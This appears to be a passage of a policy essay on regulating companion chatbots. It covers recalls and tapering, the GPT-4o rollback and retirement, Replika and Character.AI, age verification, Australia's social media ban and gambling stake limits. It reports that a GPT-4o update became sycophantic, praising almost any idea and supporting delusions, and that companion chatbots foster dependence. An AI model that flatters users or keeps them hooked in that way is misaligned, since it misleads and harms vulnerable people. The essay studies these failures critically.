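Now suppose the company improves the classifier and halves the false alarms to about 500. The total falls from 1,630 to 1,130, a drop of 31%, although just as many users are ill. The company could call this a safety improvement without stating a false number. To prevent that, a regulator should require companies to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months after each change. Clinicians from outside the company should also label a random sample of conversations, including some that the software didn't flag, since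 reviewing those is the only way to find out how many people it misses.

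## Recalling a chatbot that people depend on

A company can switch off a dangerous chatbot within a day, but some users will have built a relationship with it, and losing it may harm them too. Companies have withdrawn or altered several popular companion chatbots, so there is some evidence about how users react.

### Recall, withdrawal and tapering

The FDA calls it a recall when a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action, such as a contaminated batch. If the violation is minor or there is none, as when a company routinely replaces old stock, the FDA calls it a market withdrawal.

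Some drugs, including benzodiazepines such as diazepam, are dangerous to stop suddenly. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, and with regular use the brain compensates by becoming less sensitive to it. If the patient then stops abruptly, overactive nerve cells can cause anxiety, insomnia and seizures, which are occasionally fatal. Doctors avoid this by tapering, or reducing the dose in steps. American guidelines from 2025 suggest starting with cuts of 5 to 10% every two to four weeks. A patient on 20 milligrams of diazepam a day who cuts the current dose by 10% every two weeks would take about three months to get below 10 milligrams.

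In 2019, the FDA warned of psychological distress and suicide among patients who had to stop taking opioid painkillers suddenly. Those harms are a closer parallel to losing a chatbot than withdrawal seizures, which losing a chatbot doesn't cause.

After most drug recalls, patients can continue treatment by switching to another batch or another maker's version. When companies recalled contaminated valsartan, a blood pressure drug, in 2018, the FDA told patients to keep taking it until they had a replacement. A companion chatbot is harder to replace, because its users may not regard any other chatbot as the same companion.

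### Are bans for minors really recalls?

Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool because many companion chatbots are already on the market, and argues that legislators have already been proposing recalls in bills that critics call bans. These bills would remove companion chatbots from the market for minors, and companies could bring them back after redesigning them. Bernstein doesn't count bills that allow parental consent as recalls, because some minors would still have access. Bernstein also argues that delay makes a recall harder, because users become more attached to particular companions.

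The comparison is useful because it makes the company responsible for fixing its product. It also explains why a regulator might rarely need to order a recall. According to Bernstein, companies recall products voluntarily because they know the agency could force them to act. No American agency has equivalent authority over companion chatbots.

But a recall normally follows a finding about a particular product, while a ban covers every product of a certain design, including those that nobody has studied or that don't exist yet. Under American law, the FDA can order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious harm. Through a separate procedure, it can ban a whole type of device that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk, as it did with powdered surgical gloves in 2016. The chatbot bills resemble such a ban, except that legislators would impose it without a regulator's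 finding.

Recalls and bans also differ in how a company can return to the market. A company that recalls a contaminated drug can clean its factory and sell the same drug again. If a law bans chatbots that simulate companionship, a company can return only with a product that doesn't simulate it. Bernstein's description would fit a law that set a safety standard for companions and readmitted those that met it, but "ban" is more accurate for the present bills. A true recall power would be more useful for a specific product with a demonstrated fault, and it could also protect adults.

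### GPT-4o

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-4o model includes one event that resembles a recall and another that resembles a market withdrawal.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have made the model more sycophantic when combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

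OpenAI's automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The failure was predictable from Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

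The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it had an earlier version to return to and few people had become attached to the new one. Tapering would only have prolonged the danger. But nobody has measured how many people the update harmed in those few days, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so the older version wasn't necessarily safe.

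#### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that it did so within 24 hours.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" mentioned users' rights 52% of the time, compared with 15% for posts with little or no such language. The 52% figure is based on only 31 posts, but it suggests that some of the anger was about having no choice. The posts came from just 381 accounts,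 so they can't show how typical these reactions were.

GPT-4o's return was also only partial. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users could keep GPT-4o for fiction or work but might lose it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

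On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that people could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models (OpenAI, 2026). The percentage probably understates how many people cared, because the total seems to include free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

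The retirement was closer to a market withdrawal than a recall, because OpenAI cited low use and better replacements rather than a fault. Individual users, including those who relied on the model emotionally, had two weeks' notice and no taper. Businesses and universities could keep using GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

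Users protested a second time even though they had two weeks' notice of the retirement in February. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in the previous August. The increase doesn't show that notice made people's distress worse, because by then users had an organised campaign and two weeks to promote it.

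### Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including paying adults in other countries. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject".

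The company gave no warning, and users didn't know why their companions had changed or for how long. Moderators of a Reddit community for Replika users posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts by Replika users before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. They also surveyed 101 active users, who said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. These users were recruited from Reddit communities about the app, where the most attached users probably gather. The comparison of posts is better evidence that the change itself caused distress, though posts can't establish a clinical diagnosis.

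The researchers propose that users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. If so, a regulator can't assume that a recall is mild just because the app still works. The regulator should also specify what must change and for whom. Italy was concerned about minors and personal data, but the company responded by removing a feature that adults across the world had paid for.

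### Character.AI

Character.AI came closest to a taper, because it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending it for them in late November 2025. It gave them about a month's notice, whereas Replika gave none.

A doctor adjusts a taper to the patient, but a single limit on hours cuts some users' time much more than others'. A teenager who chatted for five hours a day lost 60% of that time as soon as the two-hour limit began, while one who chatted for an hour a day would have lost none at first.

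Some teenagers still took the change badly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban a much-needed intervention but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". No published study compares teenagers whose access was reduced gradually with similar teenagers who lost it at once, so it is unclear whether the gradual reduction helped. It is also unclear whether those who left now spend more time with friends or with a less cautious chatbot.

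### Evidence from 19 disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were using. In 20 of them the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

For 19 of the cases, the researchers examined about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified each post for signs of distress. In simplified form, their model for most outcomes was

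log-odds of distress on day t = a + bt + D(θ + ψt)

Here a is the usual level, b is the existing trend, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the trend afterwards. The full model also used posts about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for shifts in mood unrelated to companions.

After a typical change, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it showed suicidal expression rose by about 11%. If 10 in every 1,000 posts had shown suicidal expression before, about 11 would afterwards. The rise was 46% larger, measured as a ratio of odds, when the change removed something that sustained the relationship. Loneliness increased more when the company offered no help with the transition. Lack of notice made no detectable difference at first, but signs of depression then grew faster.

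These estimates average a small number of varied events, and several are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The team mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, which may exaggerate the harm. An upset community may also attract new members, so distressed posts could rise without the existing members feeling worse. Two weeks is too short to distinguish a brief shock from lasting harm.

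Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Certainty about the ending may matter too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts and found that people who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion, while those who had chosen to leave tended to move on more easily. Those who chose to leave may have been less dependent to begin with. Still, OpenAI's removal and return of GPT-4o may have encouraged users to hope for another reversal.

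A regulator should therefore have companies correct dangerous behaviour at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but end users' relationships with a chatbot gradually. If the companion itself is dangerous, the company could substitute a safer version during the taper, much as doctors give methadone to people dependent on heroin. The company should fix the last day and announce it in advance. Before then, it should let users save their conversations, choose when to say goodbye and reach a human helpline.

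### Does grief show value or dependence?

Some users would object that their grief shows how much good the chatbot did them. People mourn friends without being addicted to them, and a chatbot that consoles someone with nobody else to talk to may be worth mourning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the #keep4o protest less favourably, as grief driven by attachment and not a reasoned judgement that the newer models were worse. The posts contain both attachment and judgements about quality. Among those in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28% said that no alternative was as good.

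Grief over a lost chatbot doesn't by itself show that a user has lost control of their use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user whose companion had helped them realise that they were transgender. This user ended the relationship to spend more time in the real world, and it hurt. Another user kept loading old conversations into new chatbots to revive a lost companion, and wrote "I'm addicted and I can't stop". Both were grieving, but only the second described a loss of control.

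To get better evidence, researchers would need to record, before the withdrawal, whether people used the chatbot more than they meant to or had tried and failed to cut down, and then follow the same people for several months. If someone still slept worse and saw less of their friends long after the initial shock, the chatbot had probably been helping them. If they felt terrible for a few weeks and then did better than before, their distress was more likely due to dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial found a rise in separation distress, but it was measured while people still had access to the chatbot, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

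A company could produce this evidence by retiring a model in stages. It would randomly choose which consenting users lose access first, then compare them with those who still have it. Everyone would get the same notice and support, and anyone at risk of suicide would stay out of the experiment. Some people will have been both helped by the chatbot and dependent on it, so the results should be reported separately for those who had struggled to control their use. A taper would be sensible for all of them, but if most users were better off with the chatbot, that would be a reason to repair it instead of withdrawing it.

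## Minimum ages and age checks

Many of the rules described so far protect only children, so they need a legal age and a way to tell who is below it. Shops have enforced such ages for alcohol and tobacco for decades, while websites have mostly asked people to type in a date of birth.

### The case for an age line

The argument for a minimum age is that chatbots are more likely to harm children than adults, that children are less able to consent to the risk, and that the harm lasts longer. Each claim is harder to defend when comparing a 17-year-old who has close friends and no history of illness with a 40-year-old who lives alone and has bipolar disorder.

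Children are more vulnerable than adults on average. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Solmi and colleagues found that about half of people with a mental disorder first became ill before 18, most often at 14 or 15. Australia's government told the country's highest court that its social media ban for under-16s is necessary to protect developing brains, according to Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). But a chatbot that praises every idea is probably more dangerous to a 40-year-old, who may use it during a manic episode, than to a 17-year-old.

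On consent, Steinberg and colleagues found in 2009 that people reason about as well as adults by 16, but that impulse control and resistance to pressure keep improving into their twenties. The 17-year-old can therefore understand a warning about dependence about as well as an adult, but may find it harder to leave when a companion chatbot's messages press them to stay. The 40-year-old can normally understand the warning and leave, but perhaps not during a psychiatric episode.

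The claim about lasting harm has the least evidence. A teenager who never learns to make friends could suffer for decades, but nobody has followed young chatbot users long enough to know whether this happens. Some harms, such as a suicide or the end of a marriage, are permanent at any age.

A line at 18 would therefore restrict one person who is probably safe and miss another who isn't. But age is easier to check than vulnerability, and everyone outgrows the restriction. A rule excluding people with bipolar disorder would require them to disclose their diagnosis and might exclude them for life. Protecting vulnerable adults requires rules that apply to everyone, such as limits on manipulative behaviour.

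### What age limits achieved for alcohol and tobacco

Between 1970 and 1975, 29 American states lowered their drinking ages to 18, 19 or 20. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. In a 2001 review of studies of these changes, Shults and colleagues found that raising the age reduced crashes among the affected drivers by a median of 16%, while lowering it increased them by 10%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that minimum drinking age laws saved about 32,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

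Miron and Tetelbaum disputed this in 2009. They found that the benefit came from states that had raised the age before Congress acted, and that it faded soon after the first year. Carpenter and Dobkin compared people just before and just after their 21st birthdays, rather than comparing states. At 21, people drank on 21% more days and deaths rose by 9%, mainly from road crashes, alcohol and suicide. This is strong evidence that the limit prevents deaths among 20-year-olds, though many of them drink anyway and some of the danger is only postponed.

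The evidence on tobacco also supports minimum ages, though the effects are smaller than they first appear. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of its high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%, while in nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. Friedman and Wu estimated in 2020 that a "Tobacco 21" law covering a whole metropolitan area cut smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by about 3 percentage points. Smoking in that age group fell from 16.5% to 8.9% between 2011 and 2016, but few people that age lived under such a law, so most of the decline had other causes. Congress raised the national minimum age to 21 in December 2019.

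One argument for Tobacco 21 was that 15-year-olds often get cigarettes from 18-year-old schoolmates, who would no longer be able to buy them. Sharing is harder to prevent with chatbots because an older brother's account, unlike a cigarette, can be used again every night.

#### Shop checks and test purchases

Shop staff can't judge the age of a 17-year-old by eye, so they also check the documents of customers well above the legal age. American tobacco sellers must check photo identification for anyone under 30. Under a policy called Challenge 25, many British shops ask for identification from anyone buying alcohol who looks under 25.

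Inspectors test the shops by sending in a supervised teenager who tries to buy. A tobacco seller who fails usually gets a warning letter from the FDA first, then fines, and after repeated violations can lose the right to sell tobacco. Under federal law, a state can also lose some of its health funding if more than 20% of its shops fail the tests. The national failure rate fell from about 40% in 1997 to below 10% by 2013.

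A regulator could test chatbots in a similar way, by opening accounts while posing as a 14-year-old and asking for romance. It could run thousands of these tests for the cost of a few shop visits. But testing a face scan would require real teenagers, and software that infers age from behaviour might need weeks of conversation before it reacted.

### How online services check age

Self-declaration costs nothing and stops only children who give their real age. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reports that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reviewed Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that most relied on self-declaration. A false date of birth also continues to overstate a child's age as they grow up. A child who claims to be 14 at the age of 12 will, at 14, have an account that lists their age as 16.

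Document checks are much more reliable. The service, or a company it hires, confirms a date of birth against a passport, a driving licence or a bank's records. Children can still borrow someone else's document, and some adults have none. The larger problem is privacy, since a store of identity documents attracts thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

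#### Face estimation

Software can also estimate age from a selfie, without learning the person's name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these programs, reports that the best one it tested in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Ten years later, a program from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for 13- to 16-year-olds, the best result for that age group, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

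An average error of under two years matters a great deal close to the age limit. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with that average size. If the software admits everyone it estimates to be 18 or older, it will admit about 42% of people aged seventeen and a half. Requiring an estimated age of at least 21 cuts this to about 7%, but then about 74% of people aged nineteen and a half will fail and have to show a document.

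NIST also tests a version of Challenge 25, where a false positive means the software judged a minor to be 25 or older. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates in the first round, in May 2024, ranged from 4.7% to 35% on one set of photos. The best rate has since fallen to 1.7%, according to its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Face estimation is therefore good at recognising people who are clearly adults but poor at telling 17 from 18.

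Repeated attempts weaken a face scan further. If a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing each scan, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. The real figures would be lower because the same face tends to produce the same error, but a child can alter the result by changing the lighting or putting on make-up.

#### Behaviour and device signals

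A service can also infer age from how someone uses an account. OpenAI introduced this for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the account's age and the times of day the person is active. If the software can't tell, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers, which an adult can remove with a selfie. Most people don't have to prove their age, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, and companies rarely publish their error rates. Some social media platforms' software takes months to flag a child, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026).

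The last method uses the phone or the app store. A parent enters a child's age once, and the operating system sends each app a signal with only the age range. Apple already offers this to app makers, and a California law due to take effect in January 2027 requires operating systems to provide such a signal. It reveals very little about the user, but it is only as accurate as the age entered, and it doesn't help when a child uses a parent's tablet.

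The Australian government commissioned a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, which concluded that age checks can work, although no single method suits every service (Australian Government). Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, replied that the results contain significant gaps and margins of error. The trial also found that some suppliers were building tools to let police and regulators retrace people's age checks, which meant keeping data the checks didn't need (Biometric Update).

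### Australia's social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that doesn't can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. The government has compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

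Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by March 2026. Meta alone reported 1,536,000 such accounts on Facebook and Instagram over the first year (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026)). These totals overstate how many children were affected, because many had several accounts and some accounts were inactive.

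eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) has better evidence. The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began.

| Survey result | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
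| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among those whose child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership, partly because some platforms, including YouTube, work without an account. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The survey had no comparison group in another country, so some of these changes might have happened without the ban.

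Few children needed elaborate workarounds to keep their accounts. Of those who still had accounts, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. In 18% of cases, an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12% mentioned methods such as make-up or a borrowed document, 11% had a parent's help, and 7% used a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

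The regulator found that some platforms had made it easy to evade the age limit. At least one told users who had given an age under 16 that they could take a face scan to change it. Some allowed ten or more attempts, although suppliers generally recommend no more than five. Others let parents report an underage account only if they could prove they were the child's parent, for example with a lawyer's letter.

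The first months therefore mostly tested a ban that platforms barely enforced, and a more strictly enforced one might achieve more. eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government said it would double the maximum penalty, FBC News reported, and by October Australia was preparing to sue the companies behind the five platforms (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). However, the law may not survive the challenges that the High Court heard in November, including one from Reddit (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

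#### Chatbots under Australian rules

None of the ten platforms eSafety has focused on is a chatbot. Companion chatbots come under separate industry codes that took effect in March 2026. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a company whose companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to that material. The company can check at login or only when the user asks for such material.

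The codes thus set a minimum age for certain content but not for companionship. A 13-year-old in Sydney can still have a chatbot that declares its love every evening, provided it avoids sexual content and doesn't encourage self-harm. The codes address the missing guardrails that Bernstein describes, but not dependence.

### Four ways to apply an age line to chatbots

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also require all chatbots to verify their users' ages, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved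 the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it.

A ban is the easiest option to explain and test, since any companion that accepts a 15-year-old has broken the law. It also depends the most on how the law defines a companion. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. A general-purpose assistant that sympathises with a pupil over a bad mark already behaves a little like a companion.

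Most of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots call for a restricted version for minors. These laws generally apply when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia try to address this problem by requiring "commercially reasonable" age estimation, though Georgia requires it only in proportion to the risk that a minor could reach sexually explicit features.

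**Parental consent.** Under the CHAT Act, a federal bill from September 2025, minors could use a companion chatbot only if a parent registered the account. The CHATBOT Act of April 2026 would instead have parents set time limits and privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Parents can judge how mature their own 15-year-old is, which is impossible to do by law. But Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Congress would be choosing one style of parenting for everybody. Consent also works badly for a teenager whose problem is a violent parent. Companies would also need a good way to verify parenthood, which the Australian platforms that demanded lawyers' letters hadn't found.

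Adam's Law lets companies apply child protections to everyone whose age is unknown instead of determining ages. The merits of this option depend largely on how many adults it restricts. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software detects 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The protections will then apply to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people restricted will be adults who must prove their age or accept the limits.

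Combining the second and fourth options seems best. Everyone would start with the restricted version, and only people who wanted sexual role-play or a romantic companion would have to prove their age. Supermarkets similarly let anyone in to buy bread but ask for identification when someone buys whisky. Unlike a ban for minors, the restricted default would also protect the 40-year-old with bipolar disorder until he chose to remove it.

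### Objections to age limits

#### Help for isolated teenagers

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* applies the think tank's argument about lost benefits to teenagers, some of whom use companions for emotional support or to practise social skills. The argument has some force, because most of the young people in RAND's survey who had turned to a chatbot in distress had told nobody about it, and a ban could leave some of them without any support.

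The objection is a strong argument against excluding teenagers, but it has little force against a restricted version that could still let them talk, suggest ways to cope and connect them to a helpline. The restricted version would not pretend to love them, and there is no good evidence that teenagers need that from a chatbot. ITIF also warns that the CHAT Act's wording would cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri, in which case a child whose parents refused consent could lose access to far more than a companion.

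*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) describes ITIF's alternative, a "child flag" that parents could turn on in a device's settings. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. This would protect privacy better than any other method. But the flag is optional, so it wouldn't protect children whose parents don't know it exists, and these may be the children who most need protection.

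#### Adults' anonymity and speech

ITIF's second objection is that companies can't identify children without also checking adults. This is a heavier burden for chatbots than for alcohol, because a chatbot company could link a user's passport to years of private conversations. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring an outside company to do the check, pass on only the answer "over 18" and delete the document. People would still have to trust both companies to comply, and some would stop confiding in the chatbot.

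In the US, checking adults' ages also raises a First Amendment question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that age checks are an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdens speech that adults have a right to see.

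After *Paxton*, a state can probably require an age check before sexual role-play with a chatbot. The ruling gives much less support to a check before friendly conversation, because children have no right to obscene material but do have a right to most other speech. The court relied on that right in *Brown*, the video game case. A law like the GUARD Act, which would require a check before anyone could use any chatbot, goes well beyond what the court approved in *Paxton*.

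#### Displacement to less safe services

If companies exclude teenagers, some will move to apps with no age checks or safeguards. Australia's social media ban offers a partial test. Three months after it began, the share of children using Pinterest, which the ban doesn't cover, had risen from 16.6% to 21.8%, and BeReal's share had risen from 0.2% to 2.2%. Children also played online games more often. How often they used AI chatbots didn't change significantly, so they don't seem to have replaced social media with chatbots. However, most still used the restricted platforms and so had little to replace.

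Displacement can cancel the benefit of a ban if the alternatives are bad enough. If 60% of teenage users give up companion chatbots after a ban and 40% move to an unregulated app, total harm falls unless the new app is more than 2.5 times as harmful as the old one. The true threshold is probably lower, because the most attached users are the most likely to move and the most vulnerable to harm. Some unregulated companions may well exceed it, since they can combine sexual content with no response to suicidal thoughts. A restricted version that teenagers find worth using would keep more of them on services that a regulator can inspect.

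## What gambling regulation shows

Gambling is the closest regulated precedent for dependence on something that isn't a substance. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) describes problem gambling as compulsive gambling that persists despite damage to a person's finances, relationships or health. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the chapter of its diagnostic manual that covers alcohol and drug addiction. The criteria include betting more to get the same excitement (tolerance), feeling restless or irritable when cutting down (withdrawal), and repeatedly failing to stop (impaired control).

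How risky a game is depends heavily on its design. The average amount a person loses in an hour is

L = s × n × e

where s is the stake on each bet, n is the number of bets per hour, and e is the house edge, the share of all stakes that the game keeps. A lottery keeps a large share but holds only a few draws a week, while a slot machine keeps a small share and takes the next bet seconds later. Designers also use near misses, such as two jackpot symbols followed by a third that stops just short. In a 2009 experiment, Clark and colleagues found that people enjoyed near misses less than ordinary losses but wanted to keep playing more after them. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split between wanting and liking in chatbot users.

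### Fixed-odds betting terminals

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines in British betting shops on which people mostly played roulette. Until April 2019 a player could bet up to £100 on each 20-second spin, according to The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically*. The house keeps 1/37 of stakes on average in single-zero roulette, so someone betting the maximum on 180 spins an hour would lose about £486 an hour on average. With a £2 maximum, the average loss would be about £10 an hour.

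The campaign for a £2 limit began in 2013 with money from Derek Webb, the inventor of a casino poker game, according to its former spokesman, Zarb-Cousin (2020). In 2015 the government tried a milder rule that required people to have an account or a staff member's approval to bet more than £50. Bookmakers said a £2 limit would put 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs at risk, citing an unpublished report they had paid the accountants KPMG to write (Zarb-Cousin, in *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false*). The government eventually chose £2, and a minister resigned over its plan to delay the change.

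The Gambling Commission, which licenses and regulates gambling in Britain, tracks gross gambling yield, or stakes minus winnings, which is roughly what gamblers lose. Its *Industry Statistics* (2020) covers the first year of the limit.

| April 2019 to March 2020 | Level | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on B2 games, the kind affected by the limit | £12.1 million | −99.0% |
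| Losses on B3 games, mostly slots that already had a £2 limit | £1.5 billion | +39.5% |
| Losses on all machines in betting shops | £1.1 billion | −41.2% |
| Losses on online betting, bingo and casino games | £5.7 billion | +8.1% |
| Number of betting shops | 7,681 | −7.7% |

Many players moved to B3 games, which are much faster. A spin can take as little as 2.5 seconds, which allows 1,440 an hour. If the game keeps 8% of stakes, a player betting £2 a spin at full speed would lose about £230 an hour, far more than on roulette with the same maximum stake. The limit capped the stake (s in the formula), but players switched to a game that allows more bets per hour (a higher n).

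Even so, people seem to have lost less overall. Losses on all gambling except lotteries fell by 4.5%, or about £480 million. The pandemic closed betting shops, casinos and arcades for the last 11 days of the year, which probably explains around £140 million of the fall. Some losses may have moved online. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a blog post critical of the limit, notes that online betting revenue rose by £300 million that year after falling the year before.

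Both sides' forecasts of shop closures were wrong. Britain had 5,510 betting shops in the spring of 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission*), about 2,800 fewer than just before the limit. The bookmakers' forecast of 4,500 closures is still too high after seven years that included a pandemic, but Zarb-Cousin had predicted only a few hundred, according to the blog. Other venues partly replaced the shops. In London, the number of betting shops fell by 74 between 2020 and 2025, while the number of arcades and bingo venues rose by 42 (Blythe, 2026, *Changes in land-based gambling premises in London, Great Britain, 2020–2025*).

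It is unclear whether the limit reduced addiction. The Commission's estimate of problem gambling fell from 0.5% of adults in 2019 to 0.3% in 2022, but the 2022 figure is based on 11 people out of 4,018. With so few cases, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 0.14% to 0.5%.

This history bears most directly on rules against particular chatbot features, such as New York's list. A company barred from flattering teenagers may find another way to keep them talking, so regulators should track total use and dependence as well as the banned feature. They should also insist that companies publish the forecasts they use in lobbying. A limit on flattery would be harder to set than a limit on stakes, because flattery has no unit comparable to pounds.

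### Online slots

In 2025 Britain extended stake limits to online slots. The maximum has been £5 a spin since 9 April and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), the aim is to reduce the intensity of losses among people with or at risk of gambling problems.

Online casinos' yield still rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) shows that in January to March 2026, losses on slots were up 12% on the same months a year earlier, to £773 million, and the number of spins was up 7%. But the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and 12% fewer sessions lasted over an hour. On these figures, more people were playing, but less intensely.

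However, during the year some companies changed how they measure a session. Two figures that don't depend on that definition rose instead. People lost about 5% more per spin and about 6% more per active account.

Averages also can't show whether the limit helped the people it was meant to protect. Players lost about 3p per spin. If slots keep 5% of stakes, the average stake was about 60p, so a £5 limit didn't affect most spins. It might have protected a small group of heavy losers while everyone else played more. The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating the limits and is due to report by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

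California could have the same trouble evaluating Adam's Law, which doesn't define a continuous session. The state should set a definition before the limits take effect, then publish how many teenagers fall into each range of use rather than a single average.

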